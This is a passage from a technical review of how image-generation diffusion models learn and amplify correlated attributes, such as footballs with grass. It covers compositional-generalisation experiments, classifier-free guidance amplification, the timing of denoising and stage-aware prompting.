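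SPELUNKA measures how often things appear but doesn't establish whether an association is harmful. Someone still has to decide whether grass is a legitimate part of what a user wants when searching for "football".

### Encoders inside image generators

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, used CLIP's text network to process prompts. Later generators added or switched to T5, a language model trained only on text, and many recent ones use large language models or vision-language models (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *i1*). *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists the text encoders of several generators, and *FLUX.2* (Black Forest Labs, 2025) names the one in its main model.

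| Generator | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5 |
| FLUX.2 (November 2025) | Mistral-3, a vision-language model |
| FLUX.2 klein, a smaller version | Qwen3, a language model |
| i1 (June 2026) | T5Gemma, a newer model of the T5 type |

CLIP-style encoders can still be useful alongside other encoders. Zeng and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators with different encoders and found that T5Gemma did better overall than a modern CLIP-style encoder or large language models. Adding the CLIP-style encoder to T5Gemma improved the results further, although a larger network between T5Gemma and the generator could replace it.

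A more capable encoder may also matter less than expected. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector in a prompt with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it had the same position. The new vectors carried the word's meaning and position but nothing about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 klein still made pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, even for prompts such as "a white box on a black box". The image network evidently works out much of the prompt's structure itself. It can also learn from its training pictures to put grass under a football, whichever encoder is used.

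## What generators learn when attributes are correlated

Large image generators learn from huge collections of web pictures, and nobody knows exactly which combinations of objects and settings these contain. A generator that draws a football on a beach may have learned the ball and the beach separately and combined them, or it may have seen thousands of photographs of beach football. Experimenters can tell these cases apart only if they choose the training pictures themselves.

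Several groups have trained small generators on simple pictures, left out certain combinations of attributes, and then asked the models to draw them. Researchers call it compositional generalisation when a model correctly draws a combination that was missing from its training data, but whose parts were each present. Some of the experiments also test combinations that are rare rather than absent, as footballs off grass probably are in real training data.

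### Digits in ten colours

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *COIND*, trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours, which makes 100 combinations. Their three training collections differed in how often each combination appeared:

- In the uniform collection, every digit had every colour equally often.
- In the uneven collection, two favoured colours accounted for half the pictures of each digit. Each favoured colour had a share of about 25%, and each of the other eight had about 6%.
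- In the partial collection, each digit appeared only in its favoured colours (the 9 had just one), so 81 of the 100 combinations were missing.

They then asked each model for particular combinations in two ways. In joint sampling, the model receives the digit and the colour together and predicts the noise from both. In marginal sampling, it makes one prediction from the digit alone, one from the colour alone and one from neither, and the software combines them:

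$$\epsilon_{\text{marginal}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{4}) + \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{cyan}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

The symbol ∅ stands for no instruction. The predictions for "4" and "cyan" both include whatever any picture of a digit needs, so the formula subtracts that part once. The model can make all three predictions because the training software sometimes blanks out the digit, the colour or both. (Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make generators follow prompts more closely, relies on the same trick.)

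A model could do well in joint sampling by learning each of the 100 combinations separately. Marginal sampling is a harder test, because it works only if the model has learned "4" largely independently of colour. Gaudi and colleagues used a classifier to measure conformity, the share of generated pictures with both the right digit and the right colour. For the partial collection, they had the model generate only the missing combinations.

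| Training collection | Conformity, joint sampling | Conformity, marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Uneven | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Partial | 33.14% | 7.40% |

When the models received both instructions together, the uneven collection did no harm. The model learned the unusual combinations even though they were rare. Conformity was lower only in marginal sampling, by 12 points compared with the uniform collection. In joint sampling, the model trained on the partial collection drew about a third of the missing combinations correctly. A random digit in a random colour would be right 1% of the time, so the model had separated the two attributes to some extent, but far from completely.

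### Why training copies the link

Marginal sampling relies on the digit and the colour being conditionally independent given the picture *x*:

$$p(\text{digit}, \text{colour} \mid x) = p(\text{digit} \mid x)\; p(\text{colour} \mid x)$$

In other words, for someone who already has the picture, learning the digit adds no information about the colour. This is true of a clear picture because both are visible. But generation starts from pure noise, which shows neither, so the best guess is whatever is usual in the training collection. If most 4s there have certain colours, knowing that the digit is a 4 helps predict the colour. In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, learning that a completely noisy picture contains a football should raise the estimated probability of grass from 20% to 80%.

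Gaudi and colleagues measured how far each trained model departed from conditional independence, on a scale where zero means no departure. The figures were 0.16 for the uniform collection, 0.30 for the uneven one and 2.75 for the partial one. They trace the departure to the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its training pictures. For the invented football collection, their argument comes down to one line:

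$$p_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{football}) = 0.8\; p(x \mid \text{football, grass}) + 0.2\; p(x \mid \text{football, no grass})$$

A football on grass looks the same in the collection as it does elsewhere, but the proportions of football pictures with and without grass, 0.8 and 0.2, come from the collection. A model with the lowest possible loss reproduces these proportions. More training on the same pictures can't correct this, because a model that drew grass less often would have a higher loss.

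Gaudi and colleagues regard such weights as wrong because they assume the attributes vary independently. That is true of digits and colours but less clear for football, since people do play it on grass and 80% might be the correct figure. If so, drawing grass by default would reflect the world fairly, and the model would be defective only if it couldn't leave the grass out on request.

They also asked models trained on the uneven collection for a 4 without naming a colour, and measured the variety of colours as entropy, which is 3.32 bits when all ten are equally common. The standard model's pictures had an entropy of 1.71 bits, equivalent to about three equally common colours, while the training pictures of 4s had about 3 bits, equivalent to eight. So the model exaggerated the link between digit and colour, which doesn't follow from the argument about the objective.

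Gaudi and colleagues used points on a plane to study missing combinations. We can read the horizontal position as the ball (−1 for a football, +1 for a basketball) and the vertical position as the ground (−1 for a hall floor, +1 for grass). The training pictures cluster around three points: a football on the floor at (−1, −1), a basketball on the floor at (1, −1) and a football on grass at (−1, 1). The fourth corner, a basketball on grass at (1, 1), has no training pictures.

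Since every basketball in training lies on the floor, the model's prediction for "basketball" leads to (1, −1). Its prediction for "grass" leads to (−1, 1), because all the grass has footballs on it. Marginal sampling with these predictions produces a blob between the two clusters instead of a new cluster at the empty corner. Yet the three clusters contain enough information to find it:

$$(1,-1) + (-1,1) - (-1,-1) = (1,1)$$

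The calculation for a basketball on grass takes a basketball on the floor, adds a football on grass and subtracts a football on the floor. It is right only if the ball and the ground contribute to the picture separately, and ordinary training doesn't require the model to represent them that way.

### Penalising the dependence

CoInD, the method that Gaudi and colleagues propose, adds this requirement to the loss:

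$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_i) + \epsilon_\theta(c_j) - \epsilon_\theta(c_i, c_j) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

The first part is the usual loss. The second is a penalty that compares the joint prediction for two attributes *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ with the marginal one, using the same noisy picture, and is zero when they agree. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too high, the model reduces the penalty by making predictions that don't depend on the attributes it is given.

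| Training collection | Marginal sampling, standard loss | Marginal sampling, CoInD |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| Uneven | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Partial | 7.40% | 52.38% |

Both columns used the same network and pictures, so the network could separate digit and colour much better than it did with ordinary training. The penalty almost completely removed the effect of uneven combinations, but when most combinations were missing, the network still failed in nearly half the cases. The penalty worked better on computer-drawn scenes with six attributes, such as floor colour and object shape, where it raised conformity on missing combinations from 51.56% to 91.10%.

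Results for photographs of faces vary widely. Gaudi and colleagues trained models on celebrity portraits that included no smiling men. With joint sampling, the standard model generated smiling men correctly in only 2.51% of attempts, and CoInD in only 8.63%. With marginal sampling, CoInD's pictures looked more like real photographs of smiling men, but their conformity was slightly lower than the standard model's. A companion paper, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), left out blonde women instead. Conformity was 41.33% with the standard loss and 85.43% with CoInD, compared with 96.58% for a standard model trained on every combination. Some of the standard model's blonde women had beards, because all the blond people in its training pictures were men.

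The companion paper also tested whether such pictures can help a classifier recognise blond hair. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 55.8% when it was trained on pictures from the standard generator and 80.7% when it was trained on CoInD's. Its average accuracy was lower with CoInD's pictures, at 84.1% compared with 90.0%.

To apply CoInD to footballs, a developer would need every training picture labelled with the type of ground, which captions seldom mention. The developer would also have to decide that ball and ground should be independent, since the method doesn't learn this from the data.

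### Parts that come together late

Generators can also learn to recombine attributes without a penalty. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a standard diffusion model on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures showed only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. A small red circle, for example, differs only in size, so the pictures show what "small" changes when color and shape stay the same.

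The model first learned the four combinations of attributes in its training pictures. After about 20 passes through those pictures, it began to use blue, the rarer colour, in combinations that were absent from training but only one attribute away from a training picture. The small blue triangle differs from every training picture in at least two attributes, and the model suddenly began to generate it correctly after about 40 passes.

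Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and shape are all right, so one attribute that lags behind holds up the whole combination. In their simplest model, a network needs *n* abilities, acquires each with probability *p* at any given step, independently of the others, and never loses one. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

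$$P = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With *p* = 0.05, the probability of having one particular ability after 20 steps is 64%, but the probability of having all three is 26%. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 87%. So the combined ability appears later and rises more steeply than each part does, although each part improves steadily.

The result depended on which four combinations were in the training pictures. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training pictures were triangles. When prompted for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. The pictures gave no evidence that "small" and "triangle" were different things. Similarly, if every football in a generator's training pictures lay on grass, the pictures would give no evidence that "football" doesn't mean grass.

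Further training did not fix this. When Okawa and colleagues added large blue triangles to the training images, the model still drew triangles instead of small circles. When they added small circles, it could no longer draw some combinations it had been able to draw before. They tried both fixes on a model that was already trained, so the results don't rule out that including small circles from the start would have worked.

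### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

A model that draws the wrong picture may still be able to draw the right one. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At regular points during training, they compared three ways to produce them: giving the ordinary instruction, asking for a stronger blue than any in training, and adding the direction for "blue" directly to the network's internal activations.

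With ordinary instructions, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The two stronger methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and in none before that. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns to separate size from colour rather suddenly, and only later, if at all, learns to use this ability when given ordinary instructions.

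The same thing happened when the training portraits included no women with hats. Ordinary instructions did not produce a portrait of a woman with a hat within two million training steps, but changing the model's internal activations did after about half a million. Similarly, a generator might put a football on grass when asked for sand, yet be able to draw it on sand if someone changed its internal activations.

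Park and colleagues also studied which attribute a model learns first. They define an attribute's concept signal as the amount by which the picture changes when the attribute changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the value of the attribute and *G* is the process that turns attribute values into a picture. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the models learn colour sooner, and increasing the difference in size made them learn size sooner. When asked for an unseen combination, a half-trained model got the attribute with the stronger signal right and the other one wrong. A pitch covers many more pixels than a ball, so if this carries over to pictures of football, a generator that had never seen a basketball on grass would at first respond to a request for one with a football on grass.

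Park and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to the football problem because it concerns information missing from captions. They trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked them to generate a blue triangle. The models succeeded when every training instruction named the colour. The researchers then removed the word "red" from a growing share of the instructions for red triangles. As that share grew, the generated triangle changed from blue to purple, and when none of the triangle instructions included "red", it was red. The models had learned "triangle" to mean "red triangle". Captions that include "football" but leave out the grass create the same conditions.

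Stronger instructions, which exaggerated the colour, also helped when "red" was missing from half the instructions. All five runs then produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while three runs with ordinary instructions still failed after 2,000 steps.

This seems to contradict Kamath and colleagues, who expect few problems when captions for bananas leave out "yellow", because models can learn the word from other objects. Learning "blue" from circles wasn't enough for Park's models, but circles were the only other shape they saw, whereas web pictures show yellow on thousands of kinds of objects. Whether a model separates two attributes may therefore depend on how many different combinations it sees.

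### Variety counts for more than quantity

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on shapes in different colours, keeping the total number of pictures the same while varying the share of shape and colour combinations that appeared in training. Models that saw more combinations were better at drawing the missing ones, even though they saw fewer pictures of each combination. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently help. With 10,000 pictures of four shapes in eight colours, models that had seen 75% of the combinations drew every missing one correctly.

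The number of colours in which a model saw each shape was a good guide to the result:

| Colours seen per shape, on average | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

The top row agrees well with the results for the digits, where almost every digit had two colours and joint sampling got 33% of the missing combinations right. If surroundings behave like colours, a few photographs each of footballs on sand, snow, concrete and carpet might do a lot to help a model separate the ball from the grass, while another thousand photographs of matches would do little.

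Image recognition shows a similar pattern. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that the diversity of the data mattered, rather than its scale alone. When the data contained enough combinations of attributes, networks represented a picture as a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. They proved that a network with this additive structure can handle all combinations after seeing only a few. The calculation with the basketball on grass gives the correct result because of the same structure.

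Variety didn't help with every pair of attributes, however. When Sethi and colleagues varied the shape and number of objects together, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed low even when models had trained on 75% of all combinations, mostly because the objects touched and merged. Attributes that a model had apparently separated could also interfere with each other outside the range of the training pictures. One model handled size, position, shape and colour perfectly within that range. When asked for an object nearer the edge than any in training, it got the colour right but the position wrong every time, and it got the shape wrong in 68% of cases even though the shape was familiar.

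In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that combinations that are rare in the training data have a much smaller effect than combinations that are missing from it. They rendered scenes with spheres and cubes to find out how much of generators' difficulty with several objects comes from the training data. In some datasets, they made certain colours, positions or numbers much more common than others, following the uneven frequencies of number words in LAION captions. In simple scenes with two objects, accuracy on colours and relative positions stayed above 90% even with very uneven data and only 2,000 images.

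Models trained on 10,000 or 50,000 pictures often drew the wrong number of spheres, whether or not the numbers were equally common in training. Accuracy recovered only with 100,000 pictures. Restricting the spheres to fixed areas of the picture greatly improved counting. Models trained on 10,000 pictures also had more trouble with colours and positions in crowded scenes. Jeong and colleagues conclude that when data is scarce, scene complexity matters more than uneven frequencies.

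The more combinations of attributes the researchers left out of the training images altogether, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Adding more pictures of the remaining combinations only partly made up for this. Performance fell least for colours and most for relative positions. The wrong colours were close to the right ones, such as red or blue instead of purple, but the errors in position followed no clear pattern.

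The same decline appeared when the missing combinations were pairs of everyday objects, such as two laptops in one scene. The models often drew only one object or got the second one wrong. Learned associations can therefore cause a generator to leave objects out as well as add them. For example, a generator that has never seen a football next to a laptop might omit one of them.

### The ball is always on top

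In photographs of football, the grass is nearly always below the ball. A generator trained on them could learn "a football on grass" without learning what "on" means. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this problem with pictures of two icons, one above the other. They describe a training collection by two measures. Completeness is the share of objects that appear at least once in a given position, averaged over the positions. Balance describes how evenly an object *c* is spread over the *M* possible positions *p*:

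$$\text{Balance}(c) = -\frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{p} P(p\mid c)\,\ln P(p\mid c)$$

An object's balance is 1 if it is at the top in half its pictures and at the bottom in the other half. If grass is at the bottom in 95% of its pictures, its balance is 0.29. A collection's balance is the average over its objects.

When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, models never reached full accuracy on new arrangements, and with few kinds of icon they stayed below 50%. Accuracy also suffered when every icon appeared in both positions but much more often in one, though the effect was smaller with more kinds of icon. The share of possible arrangements included in the training pictures predicted accuracy poorly. Some models trained on fewer arrangements did better because each icon appeared in both positions about equally often.

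Chang and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of 15 household objects placed side by side. Each training set contained 44% to 50% of the possible arrangements. Accuracy on new arrangements was 48.6% with complete and perfectly balanced data, and 18.8% when half the objects never appeared on one of the two sides. Accuracy was lowest, at 10.2%, with a set that was complete but had a balance of 0.73, so completeness alone isn't enough. The models usually drew the right objects in the wrong order, because they hadn't learned to place each object independently of its usual position in the training data.

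This result qualifies the advice to collect photographs with more varied surroundings. A generator can learn from photographs of footballs on sand and snow that a ball can appear without grass. But the ball is above the ground in all of them, so they give the generator little help with drawing a football under a piece of turf.

### From small pictures to large generators

These experiments can establish causes because, when two identical networks differ only in their training pictures, any difference in the images they generate comes from those pictures or from chance variation between runs. Together, the experiments show that a diffusion model can fail to separate attributes even when its instructions are perfectly clear, and that adding more combinations of attributes to the training pictures can be enough to change this. Running the same comparison on a commercial generator would require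 retraining it from scratch.

The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, which suggest hypotheses about the human brain but don't settle them. Sethi and colleagues found that design details make a large difference. Their standard model drew circles of sizes outside its training range correctly in 51.5% of cases. A version that worked on compressed pictures, as Stable Diffusion does, was correct in 7.1%, partly because it divided the picture into far fewer pieces. A threshold such as six colours per shape therefore has no direct equivalent for footballs and surfaces.

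Attempts to bridge the gap start from large models that others have already trained. Gaudi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on portraits without smiling men. With joint sampling, where a single prompt describes the whole combination, it still generated smiling men in 56.57% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for the small model trained only on such portraits. But the web images used in its original training almost certainly included many smiling men, so the combination wasn't really missing from its training data. With marginal sampling, which builds the combination from separate parts, it succeeded in only 14.19% of attempts, and CoInD raised this to 49.15%. The small model trained on unevenly coloured digits had similar trouble combining separate parts without CoInD.

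Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 realistic pictures for each of two tasks. The model improved steadily at placing objects relative to each other but got worse at counting them, even as its training loss fell. Counting remained difficult in this larger model, although fine-tuning on so few pictures differs from training on billions.

The uneven collection of coloured digits is probably the small collection most like the web, where footballs appear on sand, snow and concrete, but much less often than on grass. If large generators behave like the digit model, they should draw a football on one of these rarer surfaces when the prompt names it, and on grass when the prompt names no surface. Training captions that omit the surface make it harder for a model to draw the one requested, as similar omissions did for Park's blue triangles.

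## How the association gets from the prompt into the picture

The prompt "a football" doesn't say what the ball is resting on, but an image generator has to give every pixel a colour, so it fills in the ground from what it learned in training. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces water in the background, and "a polar bear" produces snow. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) points out that filling in unstated details this way also lets a generator make a detailed picture from a short prompt. It becomes a problem when the prompt asks for something else.

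### From two words to a finished picture

First, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. Early versions of Stable Diffusion always pass 77 vectors to the image network. For "a football", two of these stand for the words, one marks the start and one marks the end. The other 73 are repeated end markers used as padding.

The padding after a prompt's last word can contain information about the whole prompt, because CLIP's text network processes each token together with those to its left. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) encoded phrases such as "blue apple" with and without the colour. When they combined the vectors for "blue" and "apple" with the end marker and padding from the version without the colour, Stable Diffusion generated a realistic apple that wasn't blue. They show only a few such examples, but if padding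 can carry information about colour, the padding after "football" may also carry some information about grass.

Next, the software produces a canvas of random noise, usually for a compressed version of the picture that it will expand at the end. The image network then removes the noise, often over a few dozen steps. At each step, its prediction of the noise also implies a guess at the finished picture:

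$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here *x*ₜ, ε and *c* mean the same as in the training loss, and ᾱₜ rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. At the start, the model's guess for "a football" is a blurred average of football pictures, with green in the lower half. The next noisy picture contains a trace of this green, which makes green more likely at the following step.

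### Which words affect which part of the picture

In many generators, the text influences the picture through cross-attention. At every location in the picture, the network calculates how much to draw on each token of the prompt:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The network computes the vector *q*ᵢ from location *i* and the vector *k*ⱼ from token *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights at each location add up to 1, and the location receives information from the tokens in these proportions. A patch in the bottom corner, far from the ball, can therefore receive information from the token "football". If that token's vector carries information about grass, the patch may turn green.

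An attention map, which *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) calls a saliency map, shows how strongly each location in the image draws on one token. Huberman and colleagues plotted these maps for the prompt "a howling wolf". The token "howling" had high weights at the wolf's mouth and also at the moon, which the prompt doesn't mention. In pictures of a dragon, the token "dragon" had high weights at the flames. When the prompt was "a woman writing with a dart", the model drew a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" had weight at the woman's hand, but "writing" had more.

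These maps are consistent with the idea that a word adds its usual surroundings to the picture, but they are weak evidence for it. The weights at each location must add up to 1, so the patch with the moon has to give weight to some tokens, and "a howling wolf" has few. The moon's presence might explain the high weight for "howling", rather than the reverse. Maps of single words also miss whatever the padding contributes. According to *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), the usual maps average over all steps and all attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights, although some heads are far more relevant to a given concept than others. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that attention maps are a useful signal but don't reliably outline objects. To find out whether a word causes part of a picture,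 researchers have to change something and see whether the picture changes.

### How guidance turns most into nearly all

A generator that simply followed its training would draw grass with footballs as often as its training pictures show it. Most generators don't sample this way, because the results tend to be incoherent and to fit the prompt poorly, as Bradley and Nakkiran explain in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). They use classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between what the model predicts with the prompt and without it. The same network can make both predictions because it also trained on pictures without captions, like the models for the coloured digits. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the formula for combining the two predictions:

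$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here *w* is the guidance scale, and ∅ is again the empty prompt. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect, at *w* = 1 the model samples as it was trained to, and values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. Typical settings are 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2.

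In an idealised form, guidance replaces the distribution of pictures for the prompt with

$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^{w}$$

In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, grass appears in 20% of all pictures and in 80% of football pictures. If *x* records only whether grass is present, the formula at *w* = 2 gives grass a value of 0.2⁻¹ × 0.8² = 3.2 and no grass a value of 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05. Grass then appears in 3.2/3.25, or about 98.5%, of the generated pictures. The odds of grass are 1 to 4 in the whole collection and 4 to 1 in the football pictures, so each increase of 1 in *w* multiplies the odds of grass in the generated pictures by 16.

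| Guidance scale *w* | Odds of grass | Share of outputs with grass | Share if 90% of all pictures had grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 44% |

In the last column, football pictures still have grass 80% of the time, but grass is even more common in the collection as a whole. Guidance then makes grass rarer, although it remains the usual background for a football. This happens because guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes football pictures from pictures in general, rather than simply favouring what most football pictures show. In a varied collection, grass is one of the features that distinguish them. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) discusses a related problem in picture editing, called attribute amplification, in which a single guidance scale also strengthens attributes that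 nobody asked to change.

### Why the real figures differ

The result depends heavily on the calculation treating a picture as only "grass" or "no grass". Suppose the caption "football" goes with every picture of a football and no others. Each of these pictures, with or without grass, is then exactly 20 times as likely among football pictures as in the whole collection. The formula therefore does not favour the ones with grass, and their share remains 80% at any guidance scale above zero. Bradley and Nakkiran show more generally that if two classes of pictures hardly overlap, the idealised distribution is almost the same as the ordinary one for the prompt.

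Noise makes the classes overlap again. When it hides the ball but not the broad areas of colour, a football picture differs from others mainly by being green, and the prediction with the prompt differs from the one without it mainly by being greener. Guidance should then push the picture towards green, much as in the table. It would therefore strengthen the association mostly in the early steps, before a ball is recognisable.

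Even then, the final pictures don't follow the idealised formula. The formula describes a separate distribution for each noise level, and *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains that these distributions don't determine the final output. Bradley and Nakkiran proved this with an example simple enough to solve exactly. Each "picture" is a single number, and the numbers that fit the prompt have a variance of 1. At *w* = 3, the idealised formula gives a variance of 0.5, but two standard sampling methods give 0.39 and 0.25. In this example, real guidance removes more variety than the formula predicts. The percentages in the table therefore show how the mechanism works, but they don't predict the results of any particular generator.

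### Measuring the amplification

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested how guidance affects a similar association. They trained diffusion models on pictures of handwritten digits, where each digit had its own background colour in most of the pictures, for example in 90% or 99%. When they then asked for a digit, its usual background appeared more often the stronger the guidance was. The share of generated pictures with the usual background was lower than in the training pictures when guidance was weak and there were few denoising steps, and higher when guidance was strong.

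The number of steps also affects how often an association appears. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and measured how often the lawyer had the gender that the model favours. This share rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Picture quality soon stopped improving, but the share kept rising. They suspect that the errors caused by taking a few large steps divert some pictures from their usual course. The same model can therefore produce grass more or less often depending on its settings, so a count from a single setting doesn't show exactly what the model learned.

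In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of FLUX.2, to generate faces of people in various occupations. They compared the share of women at low and high guidance. Higher guidance tended to raise the share in occupations that started above a certain point and lower it in those below. That point was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, whereas it would be 50% if guidance simply favoured the majority. An occupation with 55% women at low guidance would therefore tend to have fewer women at high guidance.

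The formula predicts this if pictures made without a prompt show more women than men, which is Kim and colleagues' explanation. To test it, they shifted the vector for the empty prompt towards "male", and the turning points moved to 52% and 50%. In a broader test with 33 occupations on FLUX.2, a similar correction, adjusted for each prompt, reduced how much the share of women varied across guidance scales from an average of 15.9 percentage points to 8.4. For footballs, the equivalent would be to replace the empty prompt with one that produces grass 80% of the time. The odds of grass would then be 4 to 1 with either prompt, so guidance would not change them.

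### Why the ground comes first

Large areas of colour are easier to make out through noise than small objects are. Suppose the noise in each pixel is ten times as strong as the difference in colour between grass and a wooden floor. Averaging over *n* pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*. For a pitch of 10,000 pixels, the noise falls to a tenth of the difference, so the green is clearly visible. For a ball of 100 pixels with the same contrast, the remaining noise is as large as the difference, so the ball is hard to make out. A network trained on such pictures learns to predict the ground at noise levels where it can't yet predict much about the ball, so when it generates a picture, it settles the ground before the ball.

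In measurements of real generators, the layout appears early. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP after every step to measure how well the implied guess at the finished picture matched the prompt. The match improved steeply at first and then levelled off, after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then, the guesses showed the main layout. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in FLUX-type generators, the attention for words such as "cat" gathers in one place while the picture is still mostly noise.

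In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found signs of the layout even earlier, in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that people can often recognise, such as "apple". From the features active during the first step, they could predict fairly well where the objects would be, although the model's estimate of the finished picture at that step showed nothing recognisable.

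They also changed the features to test whether the features affected the picture. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", for example, they strengthened the apple features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In the early steps, this moved the apples. In the middle steps, similar changes could alter the style but no longer the layout, and near the end they affected only fine texture.

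In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt during generation instead of the activations. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", added a word such as "old" at a later step, and used a vision-language model to check whether the finished picture showed the addition. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context in five generators, including FLUX.1-dev. The weather, season and time of day had to be added early, while a person's age or gender could be added later. A horse in a living room also had to be added unusually early. If the ground behaves like the weather, adding "on sand" to "a football" would work only near the start of generation.

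The digits with coloured backgrounds give a more precise idea of when a background is settled. Roos and colleagues added extra noise at different points as the noise level fell from 80 to 0. Extra noise between levels 40 and 5 affected how often a digit had its usual background, but above or below that range it had hardly any effect. This suggests that the background colour is settled between those levels.

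### When the prompt contradicts what a word brings with it

Huberman and colleagues studied what happens when these early choices conflict with the rest of the prompt. By their definition, concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that is incompatible with B. A girl smiling and frowning at the same time is a direct contradiction, because it is impossible. Children can be unhappy at Disneyland, but a model that associates Disneyland with happiness may draw them smiling. Given the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", models often put the butterfly on a flower. Another of their test prompts, "A soccer player about to kick a bowling ball", conflicts with the football that a model would associate with a player's feet.

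Their main example is the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". FLUX.1-dev began with a night scene and a moon, and both stayed in the finished picture. The researchers then replaced the wolf and the bat with a dog and a bird in the prompt for the first steps. Neither animal suggests night, so the model laid out a daytime scene. When they switched back to the original prompt, the dog turned into a wolf and the bird into a bat, but it was still day. The substitute also had to suit the layout: when they used a rat in place of the bat, nothing was flying in the early picture, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

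Their method, Stage-Aware Prompting (SAP), uses a language model to choose the substitutes. GPT-4o receives the prompt, instructions and 20 worked examples. It must briefly explain the contradiction, then write up to three prompts and decide when to switch between them. The instructions assign the layout and main colours to roughly the first three of 50 steps, the shape and pose of objects to the next four, and materials and details to the rest. In Huberman and colleagues' example of a lion doing a handstand, the prompt describes a man doing a handstand in the park for steps 1 to 4, a man in a lion costume doing so for steps 5 and 6, and a lion from step 7 onwards.

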